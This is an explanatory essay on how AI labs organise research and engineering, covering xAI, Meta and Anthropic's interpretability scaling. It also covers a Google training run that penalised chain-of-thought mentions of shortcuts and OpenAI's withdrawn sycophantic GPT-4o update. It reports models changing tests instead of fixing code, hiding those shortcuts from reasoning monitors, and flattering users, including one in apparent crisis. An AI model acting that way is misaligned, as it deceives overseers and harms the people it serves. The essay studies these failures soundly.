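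On 12 March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up" (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). He did not say which part of the original design was wrong. By then nine of the 11 co-founders had left, and Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job, was reportedly paused after its leader resigned (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, 2026).

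Musk's next moves suggest that he did not blame the shortage of researchers. He sent in managers from SpaceX and Tesla to audit the work, according to a Financial Times report summarised in iDNES.cz's *Musk zahájil další propouštění v xAI*. He hired two people from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, and SpaceX later agreed to buy the company for $60 billion. In June he said that a few dozen of the best engineers from SpaceX's satellite and rocket programmes were spending most of their time on AI, and that Grok was improving much faster as a result. JawaPos' *SpaceX Kerahkan Insinyur Starlink dan Starship untuk Percepat Grok* (2026) reported that all 11 co-founders had left by then.

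Borrowing rocket engineers is a nearly pure test of Musk's philosophy, and the early results are not encouraging. The company has kept releasing models, including Grok 4.7 in September, which came with safety upgrades (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). But in August Musk renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". In November the president of the AI division told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic, according to New York Times reporting cited in IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*. The same month the company laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

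SpaceX now earns far more from renting computing power to other AI companies than from Grok. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. SpaceX had so much to rent out partly because xAI used less than half of its main data centre's capacity in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can’t compete*. So a lack of chips does not explain why xAI fell behind. The low usage could reflect an engineering failure, if xAI's engineers could not keep so many chips working together, or a research failure, if its staff had too few experiments worth running.

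Musk has also begun asking selected engineers to explain each week what they are doing and how much computing power they have used. At that rate, an engineer who spent three years on an idea with a one-in-twenty chance of working would have to defend it about 150 times. Musk reportedly cares more about revenue per chip than about benchmark scores.

### Meta's research lab, before and after 2025

Meta, then called Facebook, hired LeCun in 2013 to start FAIR. He directed it until 2017 and was the company's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to Dartmouth's short biography, *Yann LeCun*. FAIR's researchers chose many of their own questions, published their results and gave away their code, as a university department would, and they did not have to ship a product every quarter.

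FAIR's most widely used work was a piece of engineering. Its staff released PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks, in early 2017, and much of the field, including OpenAI, came to depend on it. A lab that judged people only on new scientific principles might never have built it. FAIR's independence seems to have helped engineers as well as scientists, since a team with a product deadline would have had little reason to polish a tool for everyone else.

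FAIR also produced the first Llama, a language model that Meta released to researchers in February 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up a separate product group for generative AI that month, and it took over later versions. Two of Llama's creators left to help found Mistral, a French rival. This looked like a mild case of Xerox's problem, in which a research lab invents something valuable and some of the inventors leave to work elsewhere. In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR and the product group closer together.

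He went much further in 2025, after Llama 4 had disappointed many developers. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The new organisation combined AI research and product development, and included FAIR. LeCun was therefore publicly defending the separate research lab a month after his own company had started to end the separation.

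That October Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and from its AI product and infrastructure teams. It spared the new group, full of expensive recruits, that was training its next large model. LeCun left in November. According to NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role*, he quit rather than report to Wang. That may be part of the reason, but LeCun had also argued for years that language models were a dead end, and Meta was spending enormous sums on them. His new company, AMI Labs, works on "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and he might well have left to do this under any boss. By March 2026 the company had raised about $1 billion, according to TNW.

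Executives soon disagreed under the new arrangement. According to New York Times reporting that NDTV summarises, Wang wanted to concentrate on catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, while two senior executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth, wanted to use Facebook and Instagram data to build products that people would enjoy. Wang also reportedly complained that Zuckerberg's tight control was limiting creativity. LeCun, whom Wang had replaced as the most powerful figure in AI at Meta, had warned about this kind of management.

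In March 2026, within a year of merging research with product development, Meta set up a separate applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, who reported to Bosworth rather than Wang. Meta sources told NDTV that the change did not reduce Wang's role. According to The News International's *Meta builds applied AI organisation to improve model performance*, Saba told staff that great models need good internal tools and a steady supply of data as well as researchers and computing power. One of the organisation's two teams builds tools, and the other handles tasks, data collection and evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*. Meta therefore placed at least some of its evaluation work in engineering, although evaluation is partly research.

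Meta has since released Muse, a new family of models with an AI assistant. According to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), the launch was successful, and Tulloch, a leading researcher, had put off his departure until it was over. Meta is still recruiting well-known researchers, including Luke Metz from OpenAI (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). It also hired at least 11 of the more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left xAI by May, according to *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (Infobae, 2026). Meta clearly still values researchers, but it has become less willing to let them work apart from the main effort.

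### Google's merger, and what else was changing

Google faced a similar choice two years earlier and handled it differently, by merging its two large AI labs. Google Brain was in California, while DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was in London and guarded its independence. DeepMind had used that independence well, developing AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and later won two of its scientists a share of a Nobel Prize. But after ChatGPT appeared, Google was paying both labs to build competing language models and dividing its chips between them. In April 2023 it combined them into Google DeepMind, which released the first Gemini model that December.

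Google combined the organisations without abolishing the job titles. Google DeepMind still advertises for research scientists and research engineers, and Google kept a separate research division for other work. By 2025 Google was one of the two companies that Wang wanted Meta to catch. But Google also designs its own AI chips, has income from its search engine, and employed many of the people who had invented the methods everyone was using. It might have recovered under several different structures, so its recovery doesn't show that merging labs and keeping the titles is the best policy.

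The same difficulty affects the other two companies. Musk deleted a title at xAI, but over the following year he also merged the company with SpaceX, replaced most of its leaders and faced regulators around the world over Grok's images. The merger gave people another reason to leave, because it made some of them rich. Several used the money to start companies, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. When LeCun called xAI a failure in June 2026, he blamed Musk's treatment of the previous team, which he thought made it very hard for Musk to hire top people, Techzine reported. As a rival and an old opponent of Musk's, LeCun had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, he had predicted that merging the roles would do harm, and he gave a different explanation for xAI's failure.

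Meta's separate lab lost its independence after Llama 4 proved weak, but a product group had built that model, so it is poor evidence against separate research. Muse isn't good evidence for the merger either, because Meta also spent billions on new staff and computing power during the same period. Zuckerberg's close involvement and the argument over products would have affected the results under either structure.

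These cases are also weak evidence against LeCun because his claim is about breakthroughs that take many years, and only sixteen months passed between Musk's post and late November 2026. A company that stopped all long-term research in July 2025 could still look healthy for a while, as its staff finished turning old ideas into products. It would help to know how many projects without a launch date each company ran before and after its reorganisation, and how long those projects lasted, but neither xAI nor Meta has published those figures.

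## Interpretability at Anthropic: safety research that needed engineers

Interpretability research tries to use a model's internal activity, not just its answers, to work out what the model is computing. This could matter a great deal for safety, because a model might deceive its users without writing anything suspicious. Anthropic's interpretability work is easier to learn from than the upheavals at xAI and Meta, because one team scaled a single idea from a tiny network to a commercial model in about eight months and then published an account of what had slowed it down.

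### Many concepts in few neurons

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, every token produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Researchers usually can't understand the model by working out what each unit, or neuron, stands for, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

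The leading explanation is superposition. On this view, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activation across many neurons, called a direction, and a model can store more concepts than it has neurons if the directions overlap slightly.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so its activity can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Only two directions can be perpendicular, but the model can represent three concepts (say cats, cars and poetry) by pointing them 120 degrees apart. Neither neuron then stands for a single concept. A text about cats moves the point in the cat direction, and that concept registers at full strength. If the text is about both cats and cars, the point moves in both directions and each concept registers at only half strength. This does little harm if cats and cars rarely come up together. With thousands of neurons, concepts can interfere with each other much less.

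To separate the concepts again, researchers train another network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. Its first layer turns them into a much longer list of numbers, one for each candidate concept or "feature", and sets any negative numbers to zero. Its second layer tries to rebuild the original activations by adding together the directions of the active features. Training minimises the average of

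$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

where $x$ is the original activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. The left-hand term penalises mistakes in the reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the use of features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without that penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations from a meaningless mixture of everything. With it, the cheapest way to describe a text about cats is usually to switch on a feature for cats and leave the rest at zero.

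If the penalty counted only the strengths, the autoencoder could avoid it by making every strength tiny and every direction long, without becoming any more selective. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each strength by the length of its direction. A programmer who didn't know what the penalty was for might well have left out the length, and the code would still have run.

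### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a one-layer language model. It split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. This was good evidence for the idea, but a one-layer model is too simple for practical use. Larger models might represent concepts differently, or the method might take too much computing to use on them.

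In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the activations halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

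One feature in the largest set responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in photographs, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers forced this feature far above its normal strength, Claude began describing itself as the bridge. Other features responded to security flaws in code, flattery and deception. The team warned against reading too much into these, since a model can know about lies without telling them. For example, it would need some representation of lying to follow a detective story.

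Research judgement also affected how the team divided its computing budget between learning more features and training for longer. The team ran many smaller experiments, found that the best mix followed a fairly regular curve, and extrapolated to the large runs. The target in these experiments was the formula above, which the team called only a proxy for what it wanted. A lower score doesn't guarantee that people can understand the features or that the features explain the model's behaviour.

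This is the problem of construct validity again. To check a handful of features, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade passages from 0 to 3 on how well they matched the proposed description. They also tested whether changing a feature changed the studied model's answers in the expected way. An engineering team told to minimise the formula could have succeeded without doing either check.

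The largest autoencoder also had fewer working features than its size suggests, about 12 million out of 34 million. About 65% of its features were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle autoencoder and 2% in the smallest. Some dead features may have represented very rare concepts, but the team expected better training to reduce their number, so it evidently regarded many of them as waste.

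### Shuffling 100 terabytes

The mathematics of sparse autoencoders is fairly simple. According to *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the researchers, the hard part was moving from one chip to many. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes two of the problems in detail, and neither seems much like safety research.

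One problem was shuffling the data. Activations from the same document resemble each other, so an autoencoder that receives them in order can learn patterns that come only from the order. Shuffling was trivial while the data fitted on a single chip. When it no longer did, the team divided the work into separate jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote out its own share of the shuffled version. This was quick to program but wasteful, because 100 jobs would read everything 100 times. Shuffling took hours, and later days. By the time of the one-layer paper, the team had 100 billion data points of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

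The solution came from a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street. It works like dealing a deck of cards at random into 100 piles and then shuffling each pile. Each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and deals it into 100 files. The team gathers the first file from every job into one pile, the second files into another, and so on. If a pile is still too big for one machine's memory, the team deals it out again. In Anthropic's example, a machine can hold 100 gigabytes, so two rounds are enough for 10 terabytes and three for 1,000. The 100-terabyte dataset would therefore have needed three.

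The other problem was displaying the results. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was number 31,164,353 in its set, and no one could tell what it represented without seeing which words activated it. The team wanted to show examples for millions of features from a dataset of 100 million tokens. For the largest autoencoder, there were more than three quadrillion possible pairs of feature and token.

The software split the data and the features among many machines, each of which kept the strongest examples it found for each feature, along with ten times as many random ones. Later steps combined these lists and worked out how strongly each feature responded to the surrounding words. The last part was slow at first because the examples were scattered across the dataset and no machine could read just the ones it needed, so the team added a step that sorted the data into groups beforehand.

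The random examples help researchers avoid misnaming a feature. Suppose a feature responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge but weakly to any large red object. Its top twenty examples would all show the bridge, and a researcher who saw only those would give it the wrong name. Someone building the display without this problem in mind would probably have saved only the top twenty, since that takes less storage and those examples look more convincing.

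Without the engineering, the evidence would have ended with the one-layer model, and sceptics could have kept saying that the method would never work on a real model. The research was the only reason to collect 100 terabytes of activations. The earlier papers that developed the theory of superposition needed relatively little engineering, so more engineers at that stage would not have helped much.

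Anthropic concludes that research and engineering are "inseparable". The best support for this is how the team decided what to build. The team didn't know at first whether sparse autoencoders would work, and most research ideas don't, so it kept using the crude shuffling method until the experiments looked promising. Whoever makes that decision has to know how likely the idea is to succeed and how much work better software would take. This could be one person, or a researcher and an engineer who talk every day. A separate infrastructure department that receives requests from people it rarely meets would find the decision harder.

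However, the account is a job advert. The interpretability team had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers, so it had good reason to stress how much engineers mattered.

### Does the method help with safety?

Scaling had worried the team most. Chris Olah, who led the work, told the New York Times in 2024 that many challenges remained, but that the one that had seemed scariest no longer did. A reader pointed this out in a comment on *EIS XIII*, a critical essay about the Claude 3 Sonnet result.

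One of those challenges was finding out whether the features are useful, which faster shuffling could not have settled. Templeton and colleagues admitted that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than simple probes, which are small classifiers trained to spot one chosen thing in a model's activations. The team cut back its work on autoencoders. A probe can only find what its designers thought to look for, so autoencoders may still be better for discovering the unexpected.

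Anthropic moved on to circuit tracing, which follows how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. Outsiders can try the method on other models using Anthropic's public tools, which Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen discussed in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*. By 2026, some ordinary products also used methods that read a model's internal activity. Google lists "introspection probes" among the safeguards that run while people use Gemini 4 Argon, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). These probes are presumably closer to the simple classifiers than to a dictionary of 34 million features.

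### Was Andy Jones right about engineers?

Andy Jones, a co-author of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, had argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that safety research would need people who could build things like this. Anthropic was less than a year old at the time, and he said a shortage of great engineers was limiting its safety work.

His reasoning started from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, people worried about advanced AI could mostly just predict what might go wrong. GPT-3 was weak, but it was general enough that it might already have some of the faults of later systems, so researchers could run experiments. Those experiments needed hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage software on that scale.

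Jones also described an older kind of lab, in which researchers make a rough prototype and then hand it to engineers to clean up. He thought this arrangement was disappearing because the prototype itself now took serious engineering. He wrote that Anthropic had no hard distinction between researchers and engineers, and that the boundary was dissolving at every industrial lab he knew of.

The history of sparse autoencoders mostly supports his view. The theory came from small, cheap experiments, but within two years the team could barely run a new experiment without first solving a data-processing problem. His claim that engineers were the scarcest people is harder to assess, because he was recruiting them. A year later, Ought replied in *AI safety needs great product builders* (2022) that the field also needed designers and product managers. Ought was itself building a product, an AI research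 assistant. Employers can easily notice a shortage in the job they are trying to fill, but they are badly placed to compare it with shortages in other jobs.

One reader commented that the essay had them leaning towards becoming a research engineer instead of a research scientist, partly because the job seemed easier to get into. That advice is less sound for a beginner today.

### What employers said in late 2025

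MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The most serious shortage they described was of senior people who can supervise others. Many talented beginners want to work in the field, and some organisations have the money to hire them, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. Employers therefore look for candidates who need almost no supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust.

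In the interviews, MATS Research found that safety research and production implementation are distinct jobs at frontier labs, which also complicates Jones's view that the boundary between research and engineering is dissolving. Researchers test new ideas for making models safer, while implementers get those ideas into a product without making it worse in other ways. For example, a training method might cut harmful answers by half in an experiment but also make the model refuse to help a nurse with a question about overdoses. Finding and removing such side effects takes senior engineering skills and access to the company's systems, so labs often fill implementation jobs from their existing staff.

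Both descriptions can be true. Jones was writing about the software researchers need for their experiments, such as the interpretability team's shuffling program. If that program broke, it delayed an experiment but didn't affect chatbot users. People who write such code benefit a lot from also being researchers, whereas someone adding a safeguard to a service with millions of users mainly needs to know the service. A lab could sensibly merge research with experimental engineering and still keep production engineering as a separate job.

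MATS Research calls people who quickly run experiments on an established agenda "Iterators", and people who create new agendas "Connectors". For sparse autoencoders, a Connector might have proposed that models store concepts in superposition, and an Iterator might have tested dozens of settings for the autoencoder. Employers currently prefer Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI tools than juniors, because they noticed badly designed code that juniors often accepted.

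If this is right, the field has a problem, because its future supervisors can only come from today's junior staff. It is less clear how much to trust the forecasts. MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study, and doesn't give the number of people who expressed each view. A reader who asked how well its 2024 report had held up was told that nobody had formally checked, though the general direction seemed correct. The finding about supervisors is probably the most reliable, because it concerns the present and because an organisation that trains beginners would have little reason to invent a shortage of places for them.

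### Google's misplaced penalty

Reading activations is difficult, but many models also write out their reasoning in words before they answer. Companies scan this text for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a model is asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, and it changes the tests instead. An automatic monitor can flag this if the model's reasoning mentions editing the tests.

Penalising the model whenever such a sentence appears may teach it to leave out the sentence and go on changing the tests. For this reason, Google's stated policy, which Mowshowitz quotes, is to avoid training directly against its monitors.

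In October 2026 Google disclosed what happened when it accidentally broke this rule. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's safety work on its new model, including a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces the main passage.

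During the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the relevant words appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone tracking only the words in the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the model took about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those it didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to about 80. Because that fall is only about a tenth, much of the 61% drop in vocabulary may have come from the model using fewer of the telltale words each time.

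The mistake was an ordinary implementation bug that included the wrong text in the scoring, and the fix is to remove that text. Like the silent bugs that worried Brockman, it didn't make anything crash. Understanding the damage took research. Someone had to suspect that a model that mentioned cheating less might not be cheating less, and then find a way to measure cheating without relying on those mentions. Google also needed a comparison, because reasoning might change during training for other reasons. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. With only one small run in each condition, the exact percentages may not hold for larger models, but the comparison makes the penalty the most likely cause.

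Engineering mattered here too. Google was able to analyse a finished run only because it had kept the reasoning and solutions from different stages of training.

Anthropic has more than once accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward function, the program that scores a model's outputs during training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces for three models, Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic itself reported the error. It happened even though the staff knew well why reasoning should be kept out of the scoring and the company had spent years encouraging researchers and engineers to do each other's work. An automatic test that halts training whenever reasoning reaches the reward function would be more dependable than the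 staff's understanding, though only someone who understands the danger would think to write one.

It is still hard to say how much harm a leak of 8% does. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which also has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. If a lab could make such measurements reliably, it might be able to tell whether it needs to retrain a model after accidents like these.

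## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Google's misplaced penalty affected only a small experimental run, but OpenAI made a mistake with rewards in a model that people were using. In April 2025 it changed how it trained GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and released the result to about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

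Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and they had known about it for years. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. The update still got through OpenAI's whole review, and the company later explained how in unusual detail.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. Many users disagreed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current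 and former OpenAI employees.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying answer. A user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night its staff changed the model's system prompt, which was quick but could only partly counteract the training. On Monday they began moving everyone back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid breaking anything else, and Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that it was complete by late Tuesday. That day OpenAI said in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it published a much fuller account, *Expanding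 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates. But it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. This doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the crises, and the withdrawn version, which was available for about four days, is unlikely to account for most of them. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and faces at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from it, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

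### Four kinds of check

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Staff called the eventual winner HH.

Some of the checks were offline evaluations, in which the model answers a fixed set of prompts. They covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be. HH generally did well, including on tests of behaviour. None of the tests required before launch specifically measured sycophancy.

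Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone who wants help with a weapon. They also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. Someone who asks whether to spend their savings on a cereal cafe is neither malicious nor obviously in danger, so a far too enthusiastic answer could easily pass.

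OpenAI also had experts chat with each new model before launch, in sessions it called "vibe checks". The testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, and they looked for problems that the automatic tests had missed.

Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how people used the product. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees who spoke to the Times.

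The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had also used ratings from users to train it. If a model learns to get thumbs-ups by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-ups will make the flattery look like an improvement. The result was good evidence that the training had worked as intended, but it couldn't show whether OpenAI had chosen the wrong goal.

### How a change in rewards can favour flattery

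During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and gives some more weight than others. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted user ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.9 on user ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings a weight of 0.2, the totals are

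$$\text{candid: } 0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.5=0.74$$

$$\text{flattering: } 0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.9=0.66$$

and training favours the candid answer. The order reverses once the main reward's weight drops below two-thirds:

| Weight on main reward | Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

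The middle row matters because OpenAI often tests small changes to training separately and then combines them. Suppose two teams each propose moving 0.1 of the weight from the main reward to user ratings. Each team tests its own change, finds that candid answers still score higher, and reports no problem. When both changes are combined, flattering answers score higher. Real training is more complicated, but OpenAI said that each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own. The changes included user ratings, fresher data, and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

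OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how labs train language models, finds the explanation plausible. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he guesses that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the ratings, and that GPT-4o got high scores from it too easily. He also wonders who clicks thumbs-up at all. People click thumbs-down when an answer has frustrated them, but they may click thumbs-up only because an answer was pleasant to read.

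He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. That makes sense, because someone who has written a business plan wants to hear that it is brilliant, while a stranger rating the same answer has no stake in the plan.

According to Wall Street Journal reporting that ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o had learned from more than the new signal. It had also been trained on the choices users made when ChatGPT showed them two answers side by side, which it did millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this data were not much better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's own tests. But users loved the model, so engineers kept using the data for later updates, even though some staff had warned that using too much of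 it could make the model unsafe. Training on this data may be why the March version was also sycophantic.

### The testers and the numbers

Before the launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores and happy test users because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

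It is unclear how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, which handles ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review.

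The difference matters because a complaint about flattery is easy to test, which makes it easier to act on than a vague feeling. Someone could have given the old and new versions fifty terrible business plans and compared the replies in an afternoon.

In a 2025 post on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. Lambert is more sympathetic. He points out that new models often seem weird in ways that are hard to pin down, and that OpenAI probably had perhaps a hundred or more measurements, most of them encouraging. Researchers and engineers spend their careers improving measured scores, so trusting a gut feeling instead goes against their instincts.

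Whether it was reasonable to overrule the testers depends partly on how often they had been wrong. If they had said that every previous update felt off, and most had turned out fine, their doubts about HH would have been weak evidence. OpenAI has not published their record. But the company could have delayed the launch for a week, without cancelling it, to find out what was bothering them. That would have been a minor setback compared with the risk of giving a faulty model to 500 million people.

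### What was missing

One explanation is that OpenAI did too little behavioural research. The Model Behavior team had only about 14 researchers that summer, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. The company searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not yet for signs of psychological distress. It admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which is a question for behavioural research.

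OpenAI knew enough to test for flattery. It had forbidden sycophancy in its Model Spec, a competitor had been testing for it since 2022, and its own staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's tendency to copy its user, but says this work was not yet part of the deployment process. Ten more researchers doing the same work would probably have made no difference in April, because the people deciding on the launch would still not have had a test based on it.

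This suggests that the research lacked authority, since a behavioural researcher's concern could not stop a launch the way a bad result on some safety tests could. That best explains the final decision, because the company heard the warning and went ahead. Giving every uneasy tester a veto would delay many harmless updates. A more sensible rule might let testers demand a delay until someone has investigated a specific concern.

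Lambert has a simpler explanation, that the episode was a training and evaluation error. He thinks OpenAI made its training more complicated faster than it improved its tests. If so, engineers could fix the problem by adding a test for sycophancy, as they would after any other bug. Employees told the Times that work on such tests had already started but needed to go faster. The speed of OpenAI's later progress supports Lambert, but engineers can only add tests for problems that someone has noticed. A test for sycophancy, for instance, would not have shown whether people were starting to depend on the chatbot.

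OpenAI has since tried to find faults that nobody thought to test for. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an old model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. An automatic system then searches the new replies for bad behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, evaluated this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. But the method can be badly wrong about frequencies. One fault in GPT-5.4 was 21 times as common as predicted.

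This method would probably have helped in April 2025, because HH's replies to ordinary users would have been available before the launch. Someone would still have had to decide that flattery was a fault even when users enjoyed it. The method also tests only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a month of daily flattery affects a person.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another OpenAI method, which looks for unknown faults by examining how users respond to a model after release. Sycophancy is a difficult case for this method too, because flattered users may respond with delight.

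HH got as far as the final decision because the test was missing, and OpenAI released it despite the warning because the researchers lacked authority. The two causes are connected, because a lab that gave behavioural researchers more say over launches would have had more reason to finish the test. A shortage of research explains the flattery less well, though it may be a good explanation for why OpenAI was slow to notice harm in long conversations.

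Commercial pressure could have contributed too. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Lambert says that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading labs are not thinking about retention at all. Even if he is right, whoever approved HH could see that it brought people back more often. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked who had approved the model, and noted that OpenAI had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing earlier in April.

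### Whether OpenAI's changes worked

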